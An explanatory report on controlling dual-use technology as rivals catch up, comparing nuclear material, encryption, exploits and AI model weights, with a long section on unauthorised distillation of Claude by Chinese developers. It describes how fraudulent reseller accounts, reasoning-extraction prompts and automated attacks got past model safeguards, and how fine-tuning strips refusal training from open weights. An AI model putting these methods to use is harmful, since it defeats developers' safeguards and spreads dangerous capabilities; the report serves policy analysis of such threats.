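# Governing dual-use technology when the leading actor loses its lead

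## Dual-use technology and the assumption of a single holder

Dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses but can also be used for weapons or to cause other serious harm. Governments control it with export licences, secrecy, inspections and treaties. Companies control it by guarding their buildings, setting contract terms and deciding whom to sell to. Often the state or company writing these rules is the only one with the technology, or is years ahead of everyone else, and the rules depend on that position. Others eventually get the technology too, as happened with nuclear weapons, encryption and satellite imaging, and as is happening now with artificial intelligence (AI).

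The legal definition is a little narrower. According to EUR-Lex's summary, the European Union's export regulation covers items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. Its control list includes nuclear facilities, lasers, computers and information security. But exporters also need permission to sell surveillance tools that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, so even in law the term now extends beyond military uses.

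A uranium enrichment plant is the classic case of dual-use technology. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant spins uranium gas through centrifuges until that share reaches about 3 to 5 per cent, enough for a power station. If the operators continue to about 90 per cent, they have material for a bomb. The nuclear clause of the EU definition, which Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items* sets out for exporters in Luxembourg, covers goods that have non-explosive uses and also help in any way to make nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology still has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a country can buy its reactor fuel abroad and agree never to enrich. That is true of reactors but less true of enrichment plants, whose operators have already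 done most of the work of reaching bomb grade once the uranium is fit for a power station.

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A bank may use the same program to protect payments that an army uses to protect orders. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but inspectors have nothing comparable to measure with encryption, which also hides the messages that would reveal what its user is doing.

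The third example is an AI model that finds flaws in software. The search is the same whether the user is a programmer who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants to write an exploit, a piece of software that uses a flaw to gain access to somebody's computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, describes it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In 2026 the American company Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

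### Monopoly, lead and chokepoint

An actor has a monopoly when it alone possesses a capability, as the United States did with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A lead is the time by which one actor is ahead of the next in reaching the same capability. Every monopoly comes with a lead, but nobody knows how long the lead was until the second actor reaches the capability. In a fast-moving technology such as AI, a company can hold a series of brief monopolies, each over its newest product, while its rivals already have the equivalent of last year's. The word "monopoly" is therefore misleading for AI if it suggests a single secret that somebody either has or lacks.

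People use "lead" more loosely in political debate. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that the debate confuses the capability of the best models with supplies of talent, data and electricity, and with how widely people use the products. These other factors may contribute to a lead or result from one, but a country can have twice as much electricity as its rival and still have models that are months behind.

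A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make and that followers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and 80,000 Hours recounts that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. The Netherlands does not lead in AI models, but it can affect who does, because the best models need the best chips. A chokepoint can therefore be used to lengthen a lead, whether or not the leader controls it.

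How useful chips are as a chokepoint depends on how readily China can replace them. The Chinese developer Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas. An unnamed person with knowledge of its operations, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses that access entirely. This is a single anonymous estimate, but it is consistent with chips being a chokepoint. The obvious substitutes are the AI chips that Huawei designs in China. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks Chinese industry still struggles to supply enough training capacity and calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

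### Three assumptions behind the rules

Suppose a company has a model that can break into computer networks, and it serves only customers it has vetted. Or suppose a government refuses to license the export of a machine. Both are supply-side controls, meaning rules that limit who can obtain the materials, equipment, software or knowledge a capability requires. Both work by refusing somebody, and a refusal matters only if that person has nowhere else to go. Export-control officials have a test for this, which they call foreign availability: whether buyers can already get a comparable item from suppliers outside the controlling state's reach. For a rule of this kind to work, three things have to be true:

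1. Nobody else can build the thing soon.
2. Nobody can copy it or carry it off.
3. The people inside stay loyal.

The assumption that no one else will soon have the technology fails when a rival develops it independently. A rival with its own scientists, materials and equipment can reach the same result without stealing anything or breaking any law. The length of the lead matters because safety standards take time to bring into force. A standard that takes two years may work well if the leader is five years ahead, but if the lead is six months, the rival will have the technology before the standard takes effect. The situation is multipolar once several independent actors hold the capability and none can set the rules alone. If the original holder then refuses a customer, the customer can go to another holder.

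Theft, leaks and imitation break the second assumption. Theft is simple, since someone just takes the object or the file. Distillation is less straightforward. It means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model an enormous number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The follower never obtains the original file, but it still needs chips and a decent model of its own to start from. It also needs someone else to have built the stronger model first.

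This makes it hard to tell from the outside which assumption has failed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning staff. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the second part to drafting in a bicycle race, where the rider behind meets less wind. The division matters to anyone writing rules because a follower that relies on its own work keeps advancing at the same speed when the leader slows down, while one that relies on the leader also slows, at least to some extent.

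Disloyal insiders break the third assumption. An employee with a legitimate password already has access that security controls deny to outsiders. The American research organisation RAND (2024) advises AI companies to cut the number of people who can reach their models' files and to set up programmes against insider threats. RAND also points out that a model's design is compact enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere without copying a file. A defector may work for a foreign state, but may also leave for a better salary or publish out of conviction. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so the insiders in question are mostly private employees who can resign and join a competitor.

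Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies, groups or individuals. It usually happens one holder at a time, as when a second state builds a nuclear bomb and then a third does. AI capabilities can spread faster, because a developer that reaches one can make it available to everyone at once.

### Model weights and open release

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers little by little until the model gives good answers. The first stage, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities from a vast quantity of text and other data. Post-training then refines its performance on particular tasks. Both stages run on large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute". The share of compute going to each stage has shifted quickly. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took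 about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pretraining falling from 67% to 7%.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND puts the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes. That is a lot to send over a network unnoticed, but it would fit on a few hard drives.

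Creating a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated in 2024 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than ten trillion words of output. Reproducing a model takes chips, data and methods, while someone who steals the weights needs enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its design, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

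Most American companies keep their best models closed. The weights stay on the company's own machines, and customers send requests and receive answers. The company can monitor requests, refuse some of them, ban users and change the model quickly. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, and the developer doesn't see the requests users make. The developer will have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples they choose. Klyman and Piliero describe this as easy and inexpensive.

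A released file cannot be recalled because each copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer. It keeps running even if the developer withdraws the original or goes bankrupt. Deleting the file from the site that hosted it stops new downloads from that site but does not affect the copies people already have. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the developer cannot ensure that all copies receive safety updates either. A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

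Testing before release helps less than one might hope. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes capability overhang, in which people keep improving a model after its release, so the version in circulation can become considerably more capable than the one the developer tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes remedies including deliberately retraining a model for harm before release, to see how bad the worst case is, and tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation.

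Whether developers should release weights remains an open question. Open models let researchers find flaws, and they greatly benefit people who could never afford to train their own. The usual standard is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from what is already available. The 2025 report records a high-level consensus on this standard. It is sensible, but it means that once one developer has released a dangerous model, the next can correctly say that its own similar model adds very little danger.

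### Four technologies compared

The table sets AI weights beside fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb), software exploits and encryption software.

| Technology | Cost of copying | Visibility of production | Possibility of recall | Dependence on scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No copying; each kilogram needs fresh enrichment or reprocessing | Fairly high; plants and shipments are large | Partial; a state can surrender or dilute its stock | High; uranium or spent fuel, and specialised plant |
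| Software exploits | Almost nothing | Very low; one person with a computer may be enough | None, though a repair to the flawed software makes the exploit useless on updated machines | Low; mainly skill and time |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Very low, unless the author publishes it | None | Low; the mathematics is public |
| AI weights | Very little next to training | Mixed; data centres are conspicuous, the work inside them is not | None after a release or leak | High for training, much lower for running |

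AI weights resemble fissile material until training ends, and encryption software after that. Before the weights exist, a government can restrict the chips needed to train them. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI models. Once the weights get out, they think preventing their spread is nearly impossible. AI rules that borrow from the nuclear case are therefore most likely to work early, when they apply to chips and data centres. The exploit row is more encouraging than it looks, because although nobody can retrieve an exploit, people can repair the software it attacks, including flaws that an AI model finds, provided they get to them first.

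As of December 2026, American AI companies are months ahead of Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, and ChinaTalk's more recent estimate is six to seven. Most of the Chinese developers release the weights of their best models.

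## How rivals catch up by independent work and imitation

A rival that develops a technology on its own usually learns that it can be done, draws on shared science, waits for the cost to fall, and at some point gets funding from its government or investors. A leader that guards its own designs perfectly may still have little influence over any of these steps.

Rivals can catch up faster once they know that something is possible. Much of a research programme's budget goes on approaches that fail, and its funders usually have to accept that all of them might. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked. Within a week the American government had also published the Smyth Report, an official history of the wartime bomb programme, which left out the bomb's design but described how the programme had made enriched uranium and plutonium. There are similar cases in AI. Epoch AI's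 *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on. Several companies also quickly followed OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

### Public-key encryption, discovered twice

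Rivals sometimes develop a technology without knowing that someone else already has it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, which for governments meant a lot of work for couriers. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had read a wartime American paper on telephone security in which the listener adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. He realized that the recipient of a message could help scramble it. By 1970 he had shown that in principle a recipient could publish one key for scrambling messages and keep secret a different key for unscrambling them.

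Ellis couldn't find the mathematics to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks, a recent graduate, found it in 1973. The recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it. Multiplying is easy, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a different method in 1974.

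GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but its lead lasted about six years for the idea and less than four for a working system. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one equivalent to Cocks's. Neither group knew of the British work. Number theory was in every university library, and the spread of computers gave civilians a reason to want such methods. The American government kept trying to limit exports of encryption until 2000, when it largely gave up.

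### Bomb design and enrichment

The American government tested how far shared science would take a newcomer trying to design a nuclear weapon. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. It asked them to design a nuclear explosive that would give a small country some influence abroad, using only unclassified sources. When they wanted to test something, such as how a shell of explosive would compress a metal core, they described the experiment in detail, and the laboratory's experts worked out the result and sent it back.

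The physicists decided that a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb was too easy and designed a plutonium implosion bomb instead, which took them about three person-years. The laboratory's summary report, which the government later released with heavy redactions, indicates that the experts considered the design credible.

The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that keeping designs secret does not protect a nuclear monopoly for long, but much weaker evidence that a small country could have had a bomb in three years. Nobody built the device, the physicists did not have to produce plutonium, and their test results came from people who already knew how to make a bomb and could calculate the right answer.

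Producing the fissile material is the harder part. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, reviews the history of gas-centrifuge development in twenty countries. The basic centrifuge dates from around 1960, when the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, then at the University of Virginia, rebuilt the machine he had worked on while held by the Soviet Union after the war. Kemp argues that nearly every state can now make this machine without foreign help or any materials that export controls could realistically stop. He says that previously secret American government studies support this view, and that a small centrifuge plant is extremely difficult to detect.

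If Kemp is right, many countries don't have a bomb mainly because they haven't decided to build one. Brazil, for example, developed its own centrifuges in the 1980s and has no nuclear weapons. Kemp concludes that non-proliferation policy should go back to influencing governments' motives, because denying them the technology will no longer be enough.

### The rate of rediscovery

These cases show that rediscovery happens, but anyone who relies on a secret also needs to know how quickly. A simple model assumes that others find the secret at a constant rate, λ, as in radioactive decay. The probability that the secret survives for t years is then exp(-λt), and its half-life, the time it takes for that probability to fall to one half, is 0.693/λ. If a study finds that a proportion p of secrets are rediscovered within a year, λ is -ln(1-p).

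Software flaws provide the best data on independent discovery, because researchers can count how often two people find the same one. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) used records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, such as web browsers and the Android phone system, and found that 15 to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

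| Rediscovered within a year | λ per year | Half-life | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.059 | 11.8 years | 75% |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, low) | 0.163 | 4.3 years | 44% |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, high) | 0.223 | 3.1 years | 33% |

Ablon and Bogart could count only public disclosures when they estimated how often flaws are rediscovered. If a foreign intelligence agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, that discovery would be missing from their data, so the true rate must be at least as high as theirs and is probably higher. They also put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years, whereas a constant rate of 5.7% a year would make it about 17, so the constant rate is evidently a crude simplification.

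The higher estimate has the opposite weakness. It comes from popular software that many people were searching with similar tools, whereas an intelligence agency's stockpile may contain stranger flaws that fewer people would find. On Android, the share of flaws discovered a second time rose from 13.9% within 60 days to 20% within 90, but only to a little over 21% within 120. This slowdown is to be expected, since nobody can rediscover a flaw once the manufacturer has repaired it. For popular software, the shorter half-lives seem safer to plan with.

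When several rivals search independently, their discovery rates add. If three rivals each have a 5.7% chance of finding a flaw in a year, its half-life as a secret is a little under four years. Someone who holds 20 exploits, each with a 5.7% chance of being found in a year, has about a 31% chance of keeping all of them secret for that year. If AI tools made everybody's search ten times as productive, and λ rose in proportion, the half-life at the 5.7% rate would fall from twelve years to about fourteen months.

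Adding the rivals' rates of discovery together is only correct if the rivals are independent. In practice they read the same papers and buy the same computers, so their discoveries tend to come in clusters, as they did with public-key encryption. The model also fits a software flaw much better than it fits a bomb or an advanced AI system. Nobody discovers how to build a bomb by chance, so the rate is close to zero until a rival funds a programme, and then it jumps.

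### Why copying can still take years

Catching up may be harder than all this suggests. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), argue that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A designer learns from experience which calculations to trust, and a machinist learns how plutonium behaves on a lathe. Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost when they die, so MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a long enough halt in weapons work might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

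Their historical evidence is that later programmes generally took longer than the American one, which needed about three years, even though they knew that a bomb was possible. Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain also had far less money, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the Livermore physicists skipped most of the difficulty because they never had to make anything.

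Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that the advantage of being a latecomer has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to match the British battleship Dreadnought, because a country with good heavy industry already had most of what it needed. A modern stealth fighter is harder to match because thousands of specialised components have to work together, and the experience of making them is useful for little else. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage, and Chinese industry struggled for years to make a suitable engine.

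The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching up. Kemp describes a crude centrifuge good enough for one bomb, while Gilli and Gilli describe a fighter that has to beat another fighter. A follower can build an adequate version of a technology long before it can equal the leader, and for nuclear weapons an adequate version is enough to end a monopoly.

### What falling costs do for leaders and followers

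In AI, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, because chips get cheaper for the same amount of computing and better methods need less computing for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines the consequences. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites several estimates of the speed. The computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. Language models double in efficiency about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5 to 13. One projection is that the cost of any given capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

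If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold each year, a follower with $1 million can afford to train a leader's $100 million model after about 3.3 years. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect, and it lets more actors train such a model as time passes. They also describe a performance effect, in which the leader benefits from the same fall in cost. After 3.3 years, its $100 million buys the equivalent of 100 times as much computing as before, so the leader has moved on to a more capable model by the time the follower can match the old one.

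If the leader has R times the follower's computing power, and the effective computing power available to each grows by a factor of g every year, the follower lags by ln(R)/ln(g) years. Shared efficiency gains can therefore spread a capability to thousands of people while the leader stays ahead. The leader may even benefit more from these gains than others do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement could come from a few changes that work better in larger training runs, which only the richest developers can afford.

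How reassuring it is that the leader has a newer model depends on the capability. The newer model matters a great deal if two companies are competing for customers or two armed forces are preparing to fight each other. But if the older model can already help someone make a pathogen, the newer one reduces the danger only to the extent that it helps with defence. The leader will also usually encounter a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning.

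### Distillation and close following

Developers can use one AI model to train another, which has no equivalent in a technology like the jet engine. This method, called distillation, lets a follower acquire skills without knowing how the leader produced them, so the follower can do without much of the tacit knowledge whose absence slows other kinds of imitation.

Training on a leading model's outputs is especially useful now because of how developers train their best models. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, lets it make many attempts and rewards the ones that succeed. This is expensive because most attempts are wasted. A follower that trains on the leader's successful attempts avoids much of that waste. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small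 model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

A stronger model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers, are more valuable to a follower than its final answers because they show how to reach the result. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal experiment that trained identical models on data containing either exact reasoning traces or only the summaries that users normally see. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the models trained on the exact traces generally did better on tests of cyber capability. A follower can also use the stronger model to mark the work of the follower's model, or to write many new problems for it to practise on.

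Distillation is legitimate in itself. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI has sold customers the tools to do it. The disputed cases involve distillation without the developer's permission. Helen Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat distillation by a competitor as a breach of contract under their terms of service.

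Followers also gain from the leader in more ordinary ways. ChinaTalk points out that American developers pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A company willing to wait can buy the same material at the lower price. It can also read about methods that have already worked and skip those that haven't.

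### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies used services that resell access to American models. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

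The numbers soon grew much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the distillation figures for each firm. Seven Chinese developers were now on the list. The table leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic also named in September.

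| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude set out its reasoning before answering, and at the peak they sent almost three million requests a day. According to Anthropic, Moonshot quietly forwarded requests from some of its own customers to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It did this about 300,000 times in ten days. Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but switched to an older model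 when it found Fable's defences too difficult.

Anthropic is making these accusations against its competitors, and it has both commercial and lobbying interests in them. It identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, and in some February cases matched these to named researchers or public product plans, but outsiders cannot check the evidence. Its counts have also changed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that a letter to senators put Alibaba's exchanges at 28.8 million between April and June. The September figure, for an overlapping period, is more than five times higher and involves far fewer accounts.

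The American government supports the accusation. The FBI and two other agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the American government's allegations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports.

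The number of exchanges, even if counted correctly, does not measure how much a follower learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined the uses that Anthropic described in February and judged their impact very mixed, since much distillation is fairly routine work such as cleaning up existing data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were fewer than a fifth of the number of examples in its own small-model experiment. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are more worrying, at almost 190 times the number in that experiment.

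### The defences and their limits

Anthropic and OpenAI now concentrate on protecting reasoning traces. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three measures at Anthropic: controls on moving traces between accounts, a two-stage filter meant to detect extraction attempts, and penalties for persistent offenders, including bans and charges for blocked requests. On 12 October 2026, the company said distillers obtained 90 to 99% less reasoning because of these measures. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, it also said the system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.

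OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover hidden reasoning from its models, and compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The attackers' success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for reasoning from an earlier request. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

These are large improvements, but both companies measured their own results. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic counts only what leaves its own platform. A distiller that moved to another American provider would therefore look to Anthropic like one that had stopped. OpenAI's figures are success rates against its own simulated attackers, and real attackers may try other methods. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

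A more basic difficulty in preventing imitation is that customers have to see what they are paying for. ChinaTalk explains that when a developer uses Claude to write software, its file edits and test commands run on the developer's own machine, where anyone can record them. A follower can easily check the code by running it, train on the successful work, and add its own reinforcement learning, all without seeing the hidden reasoning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved a great deal. Chinese developers seem to have gained most from American models in coding, which is closely related to writing exploits.

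The defences also cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some legitimate developers have had to rewrite their software, and that since late September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, even from innocent customers. A company under more financial pressure might not maintain such defences, and distillers need only one good model that remains easy to copy.

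### How many months distillation is worth

ChinaTalk describes how the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, tried to estimate how much distillation helps the Chinese companies. The leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with computing power in the past, this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then used the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch AI and others have measured.

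80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows if each fourfold increase in computing power is worth the same number of months. One such increase then removes half the delay caused by a 16-fold disadvantage, because four times four is 16.

The 13-month lag assumes that effective computing, meaning chips and better methods together, grows about 13-fold a year, since setting ln(16)/ln(g) equal to 13 months gives a g of about 13. That rate is plausible, because if developers use four times as much computing each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective computing grows 12-fold. But other people convert computing power into time quite differently, and the estimated lag is sensitive to which conversion is used.

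Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies yearly growth of between about 3-fold and 10-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. The next table applies the formula to each figure. Its last column subtracts a measured gap of seven months, leaving the part of the lead that distillation and other forms of catching up would have to explain.

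| Source of the conversion | Growth per year | Lead from 16 times the computing | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, slower | 3.2-fold | 29 months | 22 months |
| Astral Codex Ten, faster | 10-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
| Institute for Progress | 13-fold | 13 months | 6 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 12 months | 5 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 8 months | 1 month |

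So the part left for distillation could be anything from one month to nearly two years, although the extremes are less convincing than the middle. MIRI's numbers in particular may already include distillation. If a later model matches an older one with a sixtieth of the computing partly because its developers trained it on the older one's answers, a high rate of catching up is a sign that distillation works. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a similar problem with the more common estimates of three- or fourfold a year. These seem to agree but measure different things, one of which is largely the result of distillation.

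The 16-fold figure may also overstate the American advantage in training. It covers all the computing power the companies have access to, much of which they use to serve customers, and American companies have far more customers. Another weakness is that the institute relied on experiments in which a small model learned from a much larger one, which left it a lot of room to improve. A Chinese model that is already close to the frontier has less room, and might gain fewer months from the same number of examples.

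The measured gap could be wrong too. It is the time between public releases, and ChinaTalk thinks the real American lead is about two months longer because American companies hold back finished models. If the gap is really nine months, and the advantage in computing would by itself produce a gap of 13, distillation accounts for only the four-month difference. ChinaTalk nonetheless believes that the total benefit of following closely behind is somewhat more than 6.5 months, once cheap data, borrowed methods and theft are included. A benefit of several months seems well supported, though not a figure as precise as 6.5.

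The new defences provide a rough test of whether distillation closes half of the lead. If it does, a lasting 90% cut in what followers can harvest should widen the gap over the next few model releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, reports estimates that Chinese models could fall as far as nine months behind. At the same time, however, the United States was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so it would be unclear which change had caused a wider gap.

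Some people in Chinese AI think their companies should stop distilling. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. By one account, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. By another, he told staff that copying Claude would at best let them keep closing the gap and would make it difficult ever to get ahead. ByteDance may progress more slowly in the short run, but it will keep whatever it learns to do for itself, however well American companies protect their models.

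## How leaks, theft and defecting insiders transfer a capability

Distillation gives a follower only what a company shows its customers. A thief or a disloyal employee can take what customers never see: a design, a working artefact such as a machine or a file, or the skill of the people who made it. The time a follower saves depends mostly on which of these it gets.

A follower who obtains a design doesn't have to work out what to build and avoids many failed attempts, but still has to find materials, build factories and learn to make the parts. Obtaining a working artefact can save almost all of the work if it is digital, because a copied file does everything the original does. If the artefact is physical, the follower has to learn how to make more. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered an exact copy the following year, but Soviet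 engineers did not fly one until 1947, even though they had complete aircraft to take apart.

An experienced engineer who changes jobs takes his skills with him. Unlike a stolen document, he can solve problems that come up after he arrives, but he usually knows only his own part of the work. The move may also be legal.

### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb project as a physicist and began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944. According to EBSCO's biography, he told the Soviets how the Americans planned to obtain uranium-235 and were developing implosion for the plutonium bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs confessed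 in London in January 1950, after American code-breakers had read Soviet telegrams that exposed him.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, arrived at Los Alamos at the age of 18. In October 1944 he approached Soviet contacts in New York on his own initiative and told them about implosion. He later explained that he did so because he thought an American nuclear monopoly would be dangerous. American code-breakers identified him, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government did not want to reveal its code-breaking in court and never charged him.

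Neither man knew that the other was a spy. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, suspected that the West was feeding him false information, but two independent reports that agreed were harder to dismiss. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one, even though Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

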